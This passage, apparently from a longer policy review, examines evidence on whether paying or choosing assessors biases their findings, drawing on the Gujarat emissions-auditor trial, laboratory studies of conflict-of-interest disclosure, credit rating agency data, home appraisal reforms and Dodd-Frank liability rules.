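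This supports the idea that the power to dismiss an assessor matters, even if the assessor still earns a fee from the market it judges. But real shareholders are harder to organise than a few people in a laboratory, and some investors prefer inflated findings.

Companies often have an audit committee, a group of board members, oversee the auditor. *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence* reports two experiments on how independent auditors appear to non-professional investors. In the first, investors trusted an auditor no more when the whole audit firm had to change every five years than when only the lead partner did. They did think the auditor more independent when the audit committee was strong. The experiments measured only perceptions, and the investors could have been wrong about which arrangement produces better audits.

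### Bias in people who try to be accurate

Assessors have less reason to lie when an outside party appoints them and their fees are fixed. These safeguards may do less to reduce unconscious bias, which the economic models leave out. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this bias, the first with professionals.

In one experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. No real client or fee was involved. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence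 and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed.

The evidence is less clear for the figures that the auditors themselves gave for each case. Those working for the company gave more favourable figures, but Moore and colleagues report a p-value of 0.081 and treat the difference as not significant. The test statistic printed beside that p-value implies one just under 0.05, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. Because the cases had no correct answer, the experiment can show that it mattered whom the auditors thought they were working for, but not which group was biased.

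The other two experiments had something closer to a correct answer, because a panel of eight professors had valued the invented company being sold at $14 million. Each experiment used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients on the price. They then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the panel's figure.

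In the first of these two experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated by how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about an eighth of the gap between the two averages.

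Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some received more if their client got a better price, and others could receive up to $10 of "future business" if the client chose to award it. The private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups, and agents on a flat fee were biased too. However, each combination of role and payment had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

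In the last experiment, every agent received a flat fee. Some never met their client, while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The two sides' private valuations still differed by more than $5 million. Agents who never met their client seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. When the agents could bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', 57% took the bet, but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

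An assessor paid a flat fee from a central pool might therefore still be biased if they think of the auditee as their client. But these agents had begun as advocates, which an auditor is not supposed to be. They were more like a consultant who later has to judge the client's controls, or a data protection officer who designs a data protection programme and then monitors it. The two experiments are better evidence for separating advice from assessment than against letting auditees pay their assessors.

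The Gujarat trial shows that incentives can curb fabrication, but it doesn't show how much they would help an honest assessor with ambiguous evidence. Duflo and colleagues present the trial partly as a test of earlier claims, some of them by Bazerman, that auditors with close ties to clients cannot be impartial. Auditors in the trial became much more accurate once their incentives changed, which seems to count against those claims. But most of the false readings were probably deliberate. An auditor who never took a sample knows that the number is invented, and one who did has little room to interpret the result.

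### Disclosure that made advice worse

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure costs little and lets everyone keep their existing business. Its supporters expect people who learn of a conflict to trust the advice less.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). The fullest account is in Cain's dissertation of the same name. In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and suggested a value. Estimators received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their own estimate was to the true value.

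In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators learned this from a note in large type in only one of those two groups. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
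| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers inflated their advice. Estimators did become more sceptical. The average gap between the advice and their estimate grew by about $2.50, but the advice itself rose by $4. They ended up less accurate than estimators who knew nothing of the conflict, and earned $1.25 a round instead of $1.59, while advisers earned more. (The differences in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.)

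Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. One is strategic, since an adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice can raise it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later studies.

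The coin experiment was flawed because even advisers paid for accuracy thought the jars held less than they did. Inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, so an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain's dissertation therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers saw recent sale prices and tax valuations that estimators did not. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

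The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed their conflict $255,000. Estimators now discounted the advice significantly, which brought their estimates closer to the sale prices, but disclosure still affected advisers' and estimators' earnings much as it had with the coins.

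People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from somebody trying to push their answer in a particular direction. Their answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

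### Experience, reputation and the case for disclosure

Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, replied with their own laboratory experiment. They first reproduced the main result, that disclosure can lead to more biased reporting, but the effect shrank or reversed as participants gained experience and had a reputation to protect. An earlier version, *Disclosing conflict of interest*, applies the question to auditor independence and suggests that the increase in bias may be an artefact of the experimental setting.

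In Cain's experiments, participants learned the true value after later rounds, but this feedback did not help estimators in the coin task. There were only three such rounds, though, and Cain accepted that people might learn to protect themselves over many more.

Later work has not settled whether disclosing a conflict of interest improves advice. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, cite three studies in which disclosure improved the quality of advice, including Koch and Schmidt's. They also cite evidence that people can feel pressure to follow advice after the adviser has disclosed a conflict, perhaps because refusing would look like an accusation. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later study, again finds that disclosure can make bias worse, and suggests that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

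Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable experiments are the unrealistic ones, because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose doctor discloses a payment from a drug company cannot be sure the doctor is lying on purpose, and the doctor may sincerely believe in the drug. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the point is fair and fits the evidence on unconscious bias.

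The two sides agree on more than it seems. Clients in laboratory experiments can learn within minutes whether the advice was good, so advisers can gain or lose a reputation for accuracy, but clients elsewhere may wait years or never find out. Disclosing an assessor's fees is therefore most likely to backfire where the assessor's accuracy stays hidden, which is also where outsiders have the least other information.

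### From chimneys and coin jars to other assessments

The back-checks in Gujarat worked so well partly because they repeated a physical measurement. A second team could return to the same chimney within weeks, use the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are too low at many plants is easy to identify. When assessors have to make a judgement, such as whether a company's risk controls are adequate, the second assessor may share the first one's bias. A bonus for agreement would then reward assessors for guessing what their colleagues will say.

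Random assignment is also cheaper when the assessor needs only a day on site. A financial auditor may need months to learn a client's books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such trades should last longer than a year. Longer assignments would save money but also give the auditor more time to adopt the client's point of view.

The fall in emissions depended on the regulator as well as the auditors. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once. If an unfavourable report has no consequences, better incentives for assessors might produce accurate reports that the audited company ignores.

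The laboratory studies are a weaker guide to the size of these effects. Most of the participants were students or paid volunteers with a few dollars at stake, no professional training and no licence to lose. The studies could overstate the bias, since a real auditor can be sued or struck off, but they could also understate it, since the participants' ties to their clients lasted about an hour and a real assessor may depend on a client for years. In the experiment with professional auditors, the auditors leaned in the same direction as the volunteers, so training does not seem to prevent the bias.

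## What records of past ratings and inspections show

The Gujarat trial randomly assigned auditors to plants, but bond issuers and rating agencies would be unlikely to let economists do the same with them. Researchers have therefore had to use records of decades of published ratings, the defaults that followed, and a few occasions when the payer or the amount of competition changed. The assessors in these records are professionals with careers and fees at stake. But auditees usually chose their assessors, and their reasons for choosing them may also have affected the findings.

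### The years when only one agency charged issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970. Its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), kept selling its ratings to investors until July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies graded many of the same bonds under different payment arrangements.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

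An economy-wide change can't explain this, because it would have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees were the cause. But the higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate. S&P could have been too strict while investors were paying, and comparing its ratings with Moody's can't rule that out.

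### Agencies that investors pay

A few agencies still sell their ratings to investors. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared one of them, Rapid Ratings, with Moody's. Moody's ratings were steadier, but Moody's was slower to identify firms at risk of default, even after the comparison allowed for its reluctance to change ratings often. Rapid Ratings also ranked firms more accurately by risk, as measured by the accuracy ratio, which is 1 if every firm that defaulted had ranked below every firm that survived and 0 if the ranking was no better than chance.

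The two agencies differ in method as well as in who pays them. Rapid Ratings feeds financial statements into a statistical model, while Moody's analysts talk to managers and use their judgement, so the better ranking may have come from the better method.

More recent evidence suggests that ratings differ more between individual agencies than between the two payment models. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, an investor-paid one. Of the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Investor-paid agencies' advantage in speed may also be shrinking. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, found that investor-paid agencies used to change their ratings first, but that after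 American reforms between 2002 and 2006 each kind of agency sometimes led the other.

Investors can also want inflated ratings, and some evidence suggests that they get them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Such upgrades help investors that must hold extra capital against low-rated bonds.

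An investor-paid agency may do more good as a check on the others. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to the firm's credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. This fits the deterrence condition, since a rival that the issuer doesn't pay raises the chance of exposure, much as the back-checks did in Gujarat. However, Egan-Jones decided which firms to cover and when. It may have picked firms that investors were starting to worry about, and S&P may have looked harder at those firms for the same reason.

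### What a valuable client gets

The economic models predict that the most valuable clients get the most generous treatment. Researchers have tested this mainly on structured debt, in which a bank pools mortgages or other loans and sells claims on them in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating, the highest grade, even if many of the loans are risky. A few banks sold much of this debt, and a rating agency could not easily replace any of them as a client.

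*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) examines the prices investors paid for mortgage-backed securities. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher interest on tranches from large issuers than on similar tranches from small ones, and the large issuers' tranches later lost more of their value. Investors seem to have correctly suspected that large issuers' ratings were inflated. But large issuers may differ from small ones in ways unrelated to their ratings.

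In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) dealt with this problem by comparing how different agencies treated the same issuer. Between 1999 and 2011, for example, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more structured debt to rate than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two agencies equal amounts. If agencies favour issuers that give them more business, S&P should have favoured Bank of America over Royal Bank of Scotland by more than Fitch did.

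Their main sample had 672 deals, nearly all European. They converted each letter grade into the extra interest that investors typically demanded for it, and averaged this over the tranches of a deal. They also controlled for the quality of the loans, using the share that was at least 90 days overdue about nine months after the deal closed. An agency that did about four times as much business with an issuer (one standard deviation more) gave ratings that implied 41% less extra interest, or about 0.04 percentage points on an average of 0.10. (Efing and Hau read a change in logarithms as a percentage. The exact figure is nearer 34%.)

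The favours were larger for deals with many tranches and during the boom years, as the models predict.

Fees seem to affect ratings of simpler debt too. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2023), in *Rating Agency Fees*, obtained data on the fees that municipal bond issuers in Texas paid to the three large agencies. Issuers that paid more than expected for the size and complexity of their bonds got better ratings than their credit risk seemed to justify.

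### Side services in India

In 2010 India's securities regulator required rating agencies to disclose which rated issuers also bought other services from them, and what share of each issuer's payments went to those services. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used these disclosures to study 7,083 firms between 2010 and 2015, of which 473 bought other services, such as risk management advice.

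Firms that bought side services had ratings about three notches better than other firms in the same industry. A notch is the smallest step on the scale, such as from A to A+. Most of that gap arose because larger and more profitable firms were more likely to buy, not because of favouritism. Baghai and Becker therefore took firms that several agencies rated in the same year, and compared the rating from the agency that also sold the firm consulting with the ratings from those that didn't. The gap fell to 0.3 notches. The gap was about one notch when the agencies disagreed about a firm and it was just below a grade that matters to regulators, such as the lowest one at which mutual funds may buy a bond.

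Firms that bought consulting from their rating agency defaulted more often than other firms with the same rating. We would not expect this if the agencies had simply known their consulting clients better.

| Firms | Average share defaulting within a year | Extra defaults among buyers of side services with the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8% | about 1 percentage point |
| Rated BBB- or better | 1.3% | about 0.7 points |
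| Rated below BBB- | 8.3% | about 12 points |

The last figure is unreliable because fewer than 50 of the observations below BBB- involved side services.

The median payment for side services was small, about 520,000 rupees a year (less than $8,000). The agencies had internal barriers (firewalls) and sold their consulting through separate subsidiaries, but these measures evidently didn't prevent the problem. Baghai and Becker can't tell whether the agencies were rewarding good customers or whether the consultants had taught customers how to do well in the agency's rating model. Investors lose in both cases, but a stricter firewall would help only if the agencies were rewarding good customers.

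In 2002 Fitch began selling clients advance assessments of how a planned deal would affect their ratings. Its chief executive had said a year earlier that the firm had considered selling such assessments and had seen the potential conflicts of interest.

### Adjustments on top of the model

Most of the effects described so far are a fraction of a notch, but the effects were far larger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). These were pools of bonds and loans, often including tranches of earlier deals. A rating agency's computer model estimated how much of a CDO could safely be rated AAA, but a committee of analysts could depart from that estimate.

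*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) uses one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 to separate what the model calculated from what the analysts added. According to Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft, 84% of the adjustments were upward, and on average they enlarged the AAA portion by 12.1% of the deal. The analysts added the most to deals that did badly in the model. In the bottom fifth, 42.6% of the average deal qualified for AAA under the model, and the analysts added another 26.8%. In the top fifth, they added almost nothing.

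The analysts' adjustments don't seem to reflect relevant information that the model left out. Neither the experience of a deal's managers nor protections such as insurance explained them, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own standard for AA. When both problems are counted, the average AAA tranche had no more protection against losses than the agency's standards required for BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating.

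Griffin and Tang did not have data on fees, so none of this proves a motive. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* comes closer, reporting that Moody's and S&P adjusted their results upward when the other agency was using more lenient assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors paid extra for the second rating. If issuers had just been shopping among honest agencies, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have defaulted less often. It seems more likely that the stricter agency gave way to keep the business.

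The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) looks back at the financial crisis and finds that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less over ten years than lower-rated ones. It concludes that having issuers pay for ratings gives a stronger and less biased signal than having investors or governments pay. But ratings can rank securities correctly even if every grade is too high. A pension fund that bought an AAA tranche because its rules allowed nothing riskier needed the grade itself to be accurate, not just the ranking.

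### Competition among raters and emissions testers

Politicians and investors often called for more competition in the credit rating market, which Moody's and S&P had long dominated. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's growth to test the effect of competition. They found that as Fitch grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, tracked bond interest rates less closely and became worse at predicting default. Any one of these changes could have another explanation, but together they suggest that the quality of ratings fell.

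However, Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and those industries may have differed in ways that also affected their ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the evidence and found that the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings depended on how one controls for differences between industries. This weakens the case that competition harmed corporate ratings.

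The evidence from vehicle emissions tests is stronger, partly because there is much more of it. Drivers in New York State choose and pay the private garage that tests their car. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The state limited what garages could charge, so they couldn't compete much on price.

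Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates and did not retest the cars' exhaust, so their evidence is less direct than that from the Gujarat back-checks. But leniency seems the most likely reason why cars passed more often at garages with nearby rivals, since it is hard to see how competition between garages would make the cars cleaner.

A driver gains nothing from a garage's reputation for accuracy, because nobody pays more for a car that passed a strict test. A bond issuer does benefit from a credible rating, and this difference may explain why competition has a clearer effect on garages than on rating agencies. An AI developer that hires an auditor only to satisfy a legal requirement would be in much the same position as the driver.

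### Analysts who go to work for clients

Two studies of rating analysts who changed jobs seem to contradict each other. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left to join a company they had been rating. Before the move, these analysts' ratings of their future employer became more generous relative to another agency's ratings of the same company. Their ratings of other companies did not become more generous, so general leniency does not explain the change.

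Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that Moody's structured debt analysts who later joined investment banks were more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. Banks apparently wanted people who were good at judging risk, so the hope of a job gave analysts a reason to be careful.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia looked at how an analyst treated one company, the future employer, while Kempf looked at everything an analyst rated, most of which had no connection with the bank that later hired the analyst. Kempf also found that the extra accuracy did not extend to securities that the future employer had arranged, which fits the first study's result. An analyst can therefore impress the industry with careful work and still favour one firm in it.

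A cooling-off period that banned all moves to the industry would remove a reason for analysts to do good work. A better rule would target an analyst's dealings with the firm that hires them, for instance by having a colleague review the analyst's ratings of that firm again after the analyst leaves.

### Who pays the factory auditor

Clothing brands and other large buyers send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and either the buyer or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

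Audit teams also reported fewer problems when a member had audited the same factory before, which supports rotating individual auditors. Less trained and less experienced teams found fewer problems too, and changing who pays them would not fix that.

Buyers may be more likely to pay for an audit when they already suspect a factory, and those factories would have more violations to find. A factory may also have fewer violations on an auditor's second visit because it fixed the problems from the first. Short and colleagues controlled for many differences between factories, but they had no measure of conditions inside them other than the audits. However, the payment effect is in the same direction as in the randomised trial in Gujarat.

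### Clients choose, and bad years are rare

Comparing two agencies' ratings of the same firm rules out differences between firms as an explanation, but the firm still chose which agency to give more business. Three honest agencies could rate a firm differently by chance, and the firm may well buy consulting from the one with the best opinion of it. That agency's rating will then be higher than the others'. Such firms will also default more often than these ratings imply, because the most favourable of several honest opinions is usually too favourable, as in the shopping model. These are the two main results from India, and they could arise this way without any agency selling a rating.

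Baghai and Becker found that payments in one year were associated with higher ratings in the next. But ratings change slowly, so an agency's favourable opinion could have come before the payments. Efing and Hau's result is open to the same objection, since issuers may have taken more deals to agencies whose methods happened to suit them. Which came first matters for policy, because a ban on side services would stop agencies from rewarding customers but would not stop a firm from picking its most optimistic assessor.

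Most of the studies also compare one assessor with another, so they can't detect a bias that all assessors share. If every agency is equally lenient to a large bank, the comparison shows no favouritism. Efing and Hau acknowledge that they measure only relative favouritism.

Defaults are a better measure, but good borrowers rarely default. Suppose two agencies each rate 500 bonds BBB, and in an ordinary year 0.2% of the honest agency's bonds default and 0.4% of the lax one's. That is one default against two, too small a difference to distinguish from luck. In a crisis with ten times as many defaults, the figures would be 10 and 20. The difference would be much clearer, but investors would already have lost their money.

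The Indian data include more than 700 records of default, but for most purchases of side services, those records can't show whether the firm's rating was too high. About 65% of the observations with side services were of firms rated AA or AAA, and no firm with either rating defaulted in the following year.

### Private ratings for insurers

The same difficulty is central to a current dispute about American life insurers. They have put a growing share of their money into private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other lenders negotiate directly with borrowers. Regulators base the capital an insurer must hold partly on the ratings of its investments, so a better rating saves the insurer money. Many private loans have only a private letter rating, which the agency gives to the parties to the deal but does not publish, so outsiders can't compare it with anything.

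Credit analysts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American state regulators set common standards, graded a sample of about a hundred of these investments. The private ratings were well over two notches more generous on average. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned that small agencies' commercial incentives could lead them to inflate their ratings of insurers' private investments. A month later Colm Kelleher, chairman of the bank UBS, compared the insurers' search for favourable ratings with what had happened to structured debt before 2008. Since January 2026 the association's analysts have been able to challenge a rating they think is at least three notches too high.

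The agencies reject the charge. Kroll Bond Rating Agency, one of the larger newcomers, has argued that a rating should be judged by how the debt performs, and that a regulator's disagreement doesn't show the agency was wrong. Egan-Jones also defends its work. Academics had studied it as the investor-paid alternative, and it has since become one of the busiest raters of private loans.

The agencies have a point, because the regulators' grades are a second opinion and may be too harsh. But the performance test the agencies prefer will be slow, and its results will be easy to obscure. Private loans rarely trade, so there is no market price to show that a rating is out of date. A lender can also delay a default that would have counted against the rating, by giving a struggling borrower more time or adding unpaid interest to the debt.

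## Studies of reforms to rating agencies and company auditors

Enron's collapse in 2001 led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which rewrote the rules for the auditors of listed companies. The failure of highly rated mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008 led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened the rules for rating agencies. The European Union passed its own versions of many of these rules. Researchers can compare assessments made before and after each change, so they rely less on comparing clients that chose different assessors.

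These comparisons have their own weaknesses. Lawmakers tend to change several rules at once. Sarbanes-Oxley introduced public inspections, a list of banned side services and faster rotation of lead audit partners, all within about two years. Lawmakers also tend to act just after a disaster, when assessors would probably have become more careful anyway. The most useful studies compare assessors covered by a new rule with assessors it did not cover.

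### A board to assign raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers of structured debt from choosing which agency first rated a new deal. A board made up mostly of investors would have assigned an agency to each deal, either by lottery or partly on past accuracy. The issuer would still have paid for the rating and could have bought more from agencies of its choice, but investors would always have had one from an agency the issuer had not picked.

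Negotiators from the two houses of Congress turned the plan into a study. The law firm Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the final text required the SEC to examine whether a public utility or an industry body could assign the agencies. The SEC then had to set up such a system unless it found that an alternative would serve investors better. The same section weakened this duty by letting the SEC decide what rule was necessary or appropriate.

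The SEC invited comments in May 2011 with its *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*. Its staff reviewed 32 letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. The staff sent their report to Congress in December 2012, about five months late. They considered three options, which the law firm Orrick lists as an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on sharing deal data, and new ways of paying agencies. They recommended none of the three. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff proposed a roundtable and wanted more research before the SEC decided anything.

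The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but never adopted an assignment system. The reasons are only partly known. A board that rewarded accurate agencies would have had to judge their ratings, and federal law forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Opponents also warned that investors would treat a rating from an officially assigned agency as officially approved. By 2013 banks were selling far less of the debt the plan covered, which probably made the plan less urgent. No agency ever rated a deal under the plan, so it offers no evidence on how assigned agencies would behave.

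### Keeping loan staff away from home appraisers

A milder form of outside appointment did take effect in American mortgage lending. An appraiser estimates what a house is worth, so that the lender knows whether selling it would cover the loan. Loan officers and brokers usually earn a commission only if the loan goes through, and a valuation below the agreed price can stop the loan. Until 2009, they often picked the appraiser. If agreed prices were right on average and appraisers ignored them, about half of all valuations would fall below the agreed price. Cho and Megbolugbe found in 1996 that few did.

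An investigation by Andrew Cuomo, the New York attorney general who also negotiated the 2008 fee agreement with rating agencies, led to the Home Valuation Code of Conduct. From May 2009, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, refused to buy loans if the lender's sales staff had chosen the appraiser. The lender could still choose and pay the appraiser, but only people whose income did not depend on the loan could make the choice.

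Ding and Nakamura (2015), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct on Appraisal*, studied the code using data on both approved and rejected mortgage applications. Records of completed loans would miss many low valuations, because a low valuation often ends an application. Under the code, inflated valuations became less likely and low ones significantly more common, but valuations remained inflated on average.

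The code also made it harder to get a mortgage in the middle of a housing crisis. Some of the buyers who lost their loans were presumably about to overpay. Others had probably agreed a fair price but had an appraiser who was too cautious. Prices were falling and few houses were selling, so an honest appraiser could easily have valued a house too high or too low. The results show that valuations were less inflated on average, but they don't show that each one became more accurate.

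Appraisers normally see the agreed price before they value a house, so under the code they could still aim for that price, deliberately or not. Many lenders also handed the choice of appraiser to appraisal management companies, which kept part of the fee, and appraisers complained that the rest was too little to pay for careful work. Dodd-Frank later required lenders to pay a "customary and reasonable" fee. The Gujarat trial avoided this problem by raising auditors' pay when it stopped plants from choosing their auditors.

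### Second opinions from agencies that nobody hired

A rating agency that the issuer did not hire has no fee to lose by being harsh, but it usually can't see the confidential data behind a structured deal. In 2009 the SEC amended its Rule 17g-5 to give other agencies access to this data so that more of them could rate such deals. The hired agency must keep a password-protected website that lists every structured deal it is rating for the first time. It must also get the bank that arranged the deal to promise other agencies the same information it gives the hired agency, at the same time, as Chapman describes. The rule was meant to raise the chance of exposure in the deterrence condition.

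As a condition of the rule, an agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them. DFIN (2023), which sells software for sharing the data, calls this the "10 times/10% test". An agency that looked at 50 deals would have to rate five and keep those ratings up to date, probably without a fee.

Hardly any unsolicited ratings followed Rule 17g-5. Agencies sometimes published critical comments on deals they had not rated, which at least showed investors that someone disagreed. But a comment takes much less work than a rating, and an agency that lost the business has its own reason to complain. People doubted the rule from the start, according to Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?*

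Besides the lack of pay, the rule was also weak because it relied on rating agencies to criticize the deals of banks they may want to work for later. The back-checkers in Gujarat had no customers to offend.

The industry did see one benefit. Kevin Duignan, then head of structured finance at Fitch, said that "rating agency information arbitrage has been eliminated", according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013). He meant that all the agencies now received the same information, so an arranger could no longer give one of them a more flattering account. This helps honest agencies, but doesn't stop an arranger from hiring the most lenient one.

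In 2013, the EU required issuers of structured debt to hire at least two rating agencies. Bolton and colleagues' model supports such a rule, but it includes only two agencies. With more agencies to choose from, an issuer can still hire the two most generous.

Dodd-Frank may also have reduced ratings shopping by telling federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their own rules, which would give issuers less reason to seek a favourable rating. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that companies near the border of investment grade became less likely to buy a third rating, typically from Fitch, for a new bond. When Moody's and S&P put a company on opposite sides of that border, a third rating also had much less effect on the interest the company paid.

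### Liability and more cautious ratings

Rating agencies sued in American courts used to defend their ratings as free speech. To overcome that defence, an investor had to show that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and most cases never reached trial. Dodd-Frank let investors proceed with a lawsuit if they could show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. It also made agencies liable as experts for errors in a new security's registration documents if they agreed to let the issuer include their ratings.

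The agencies refused to give their consent. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the expert rule for structured debt. It kept the rule for corporate bonds, where the agencies continued to withhold consent and so avoided the liability. An assessor that can decline work has some power over which liabilities it accepts, particularly when the market can't function without its assessments.

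The Dodd-Frank Act's changes making it easier to sue rating agencies remained in force. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings from 2006 until the law passed in July 2010 with ratings from the following 22 months. The odds that a bond was rated below investment grade were 1.19 times higher after the law, other things being equal. If 30% of bonds had been rated below investment grade before, the share would have risen to about 34%.

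The lower ratings don't seem to have been better. Dimitrov and colleagues call a rating below investment grade a "false warning" if the bond does not default within a year. The odds of a false warning rose 1.84 times after the law. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Before the law, a downgrade lowered a company's bond price by 1.02% on average and its share price by 2.46%. Afterwards the falls were 0.65% and 1.25%. The bond market's response to upgrades did not change.

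Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to unequal penalties. An agency may be sued if a bond it rated highly defaults, but it is unlikely to be sued for giving a low rating to a company that survives. It can therefore protect itself by rating every company lower. Investors understand this and learn less from each downgrade, so some of what the analysts know never reaches them.

One reason for caution about the study is that the law applied to every registered agency, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Dimitrov and colleagues instead compared industries, and found larger effects where Fitch had a small market share. They reason that Moody's and S&P have more future profit to protect there. In the quarter of industries with the lowest Fitch share, the odds of a false warning rose 8.21 times. But this test relies on the same reasoning as Becker and Milbourn's study of Fitch's growth,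 which Bae and colleagues called into question.

The definition of a false warning is also broad. Most bonds below investment grade survive any given year, and more survive in a recovery, so the number of false warnings can rise even if the agencies rate bonds as they did before. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions and got similar results, but the second period was short and followed an exceptional crisis.

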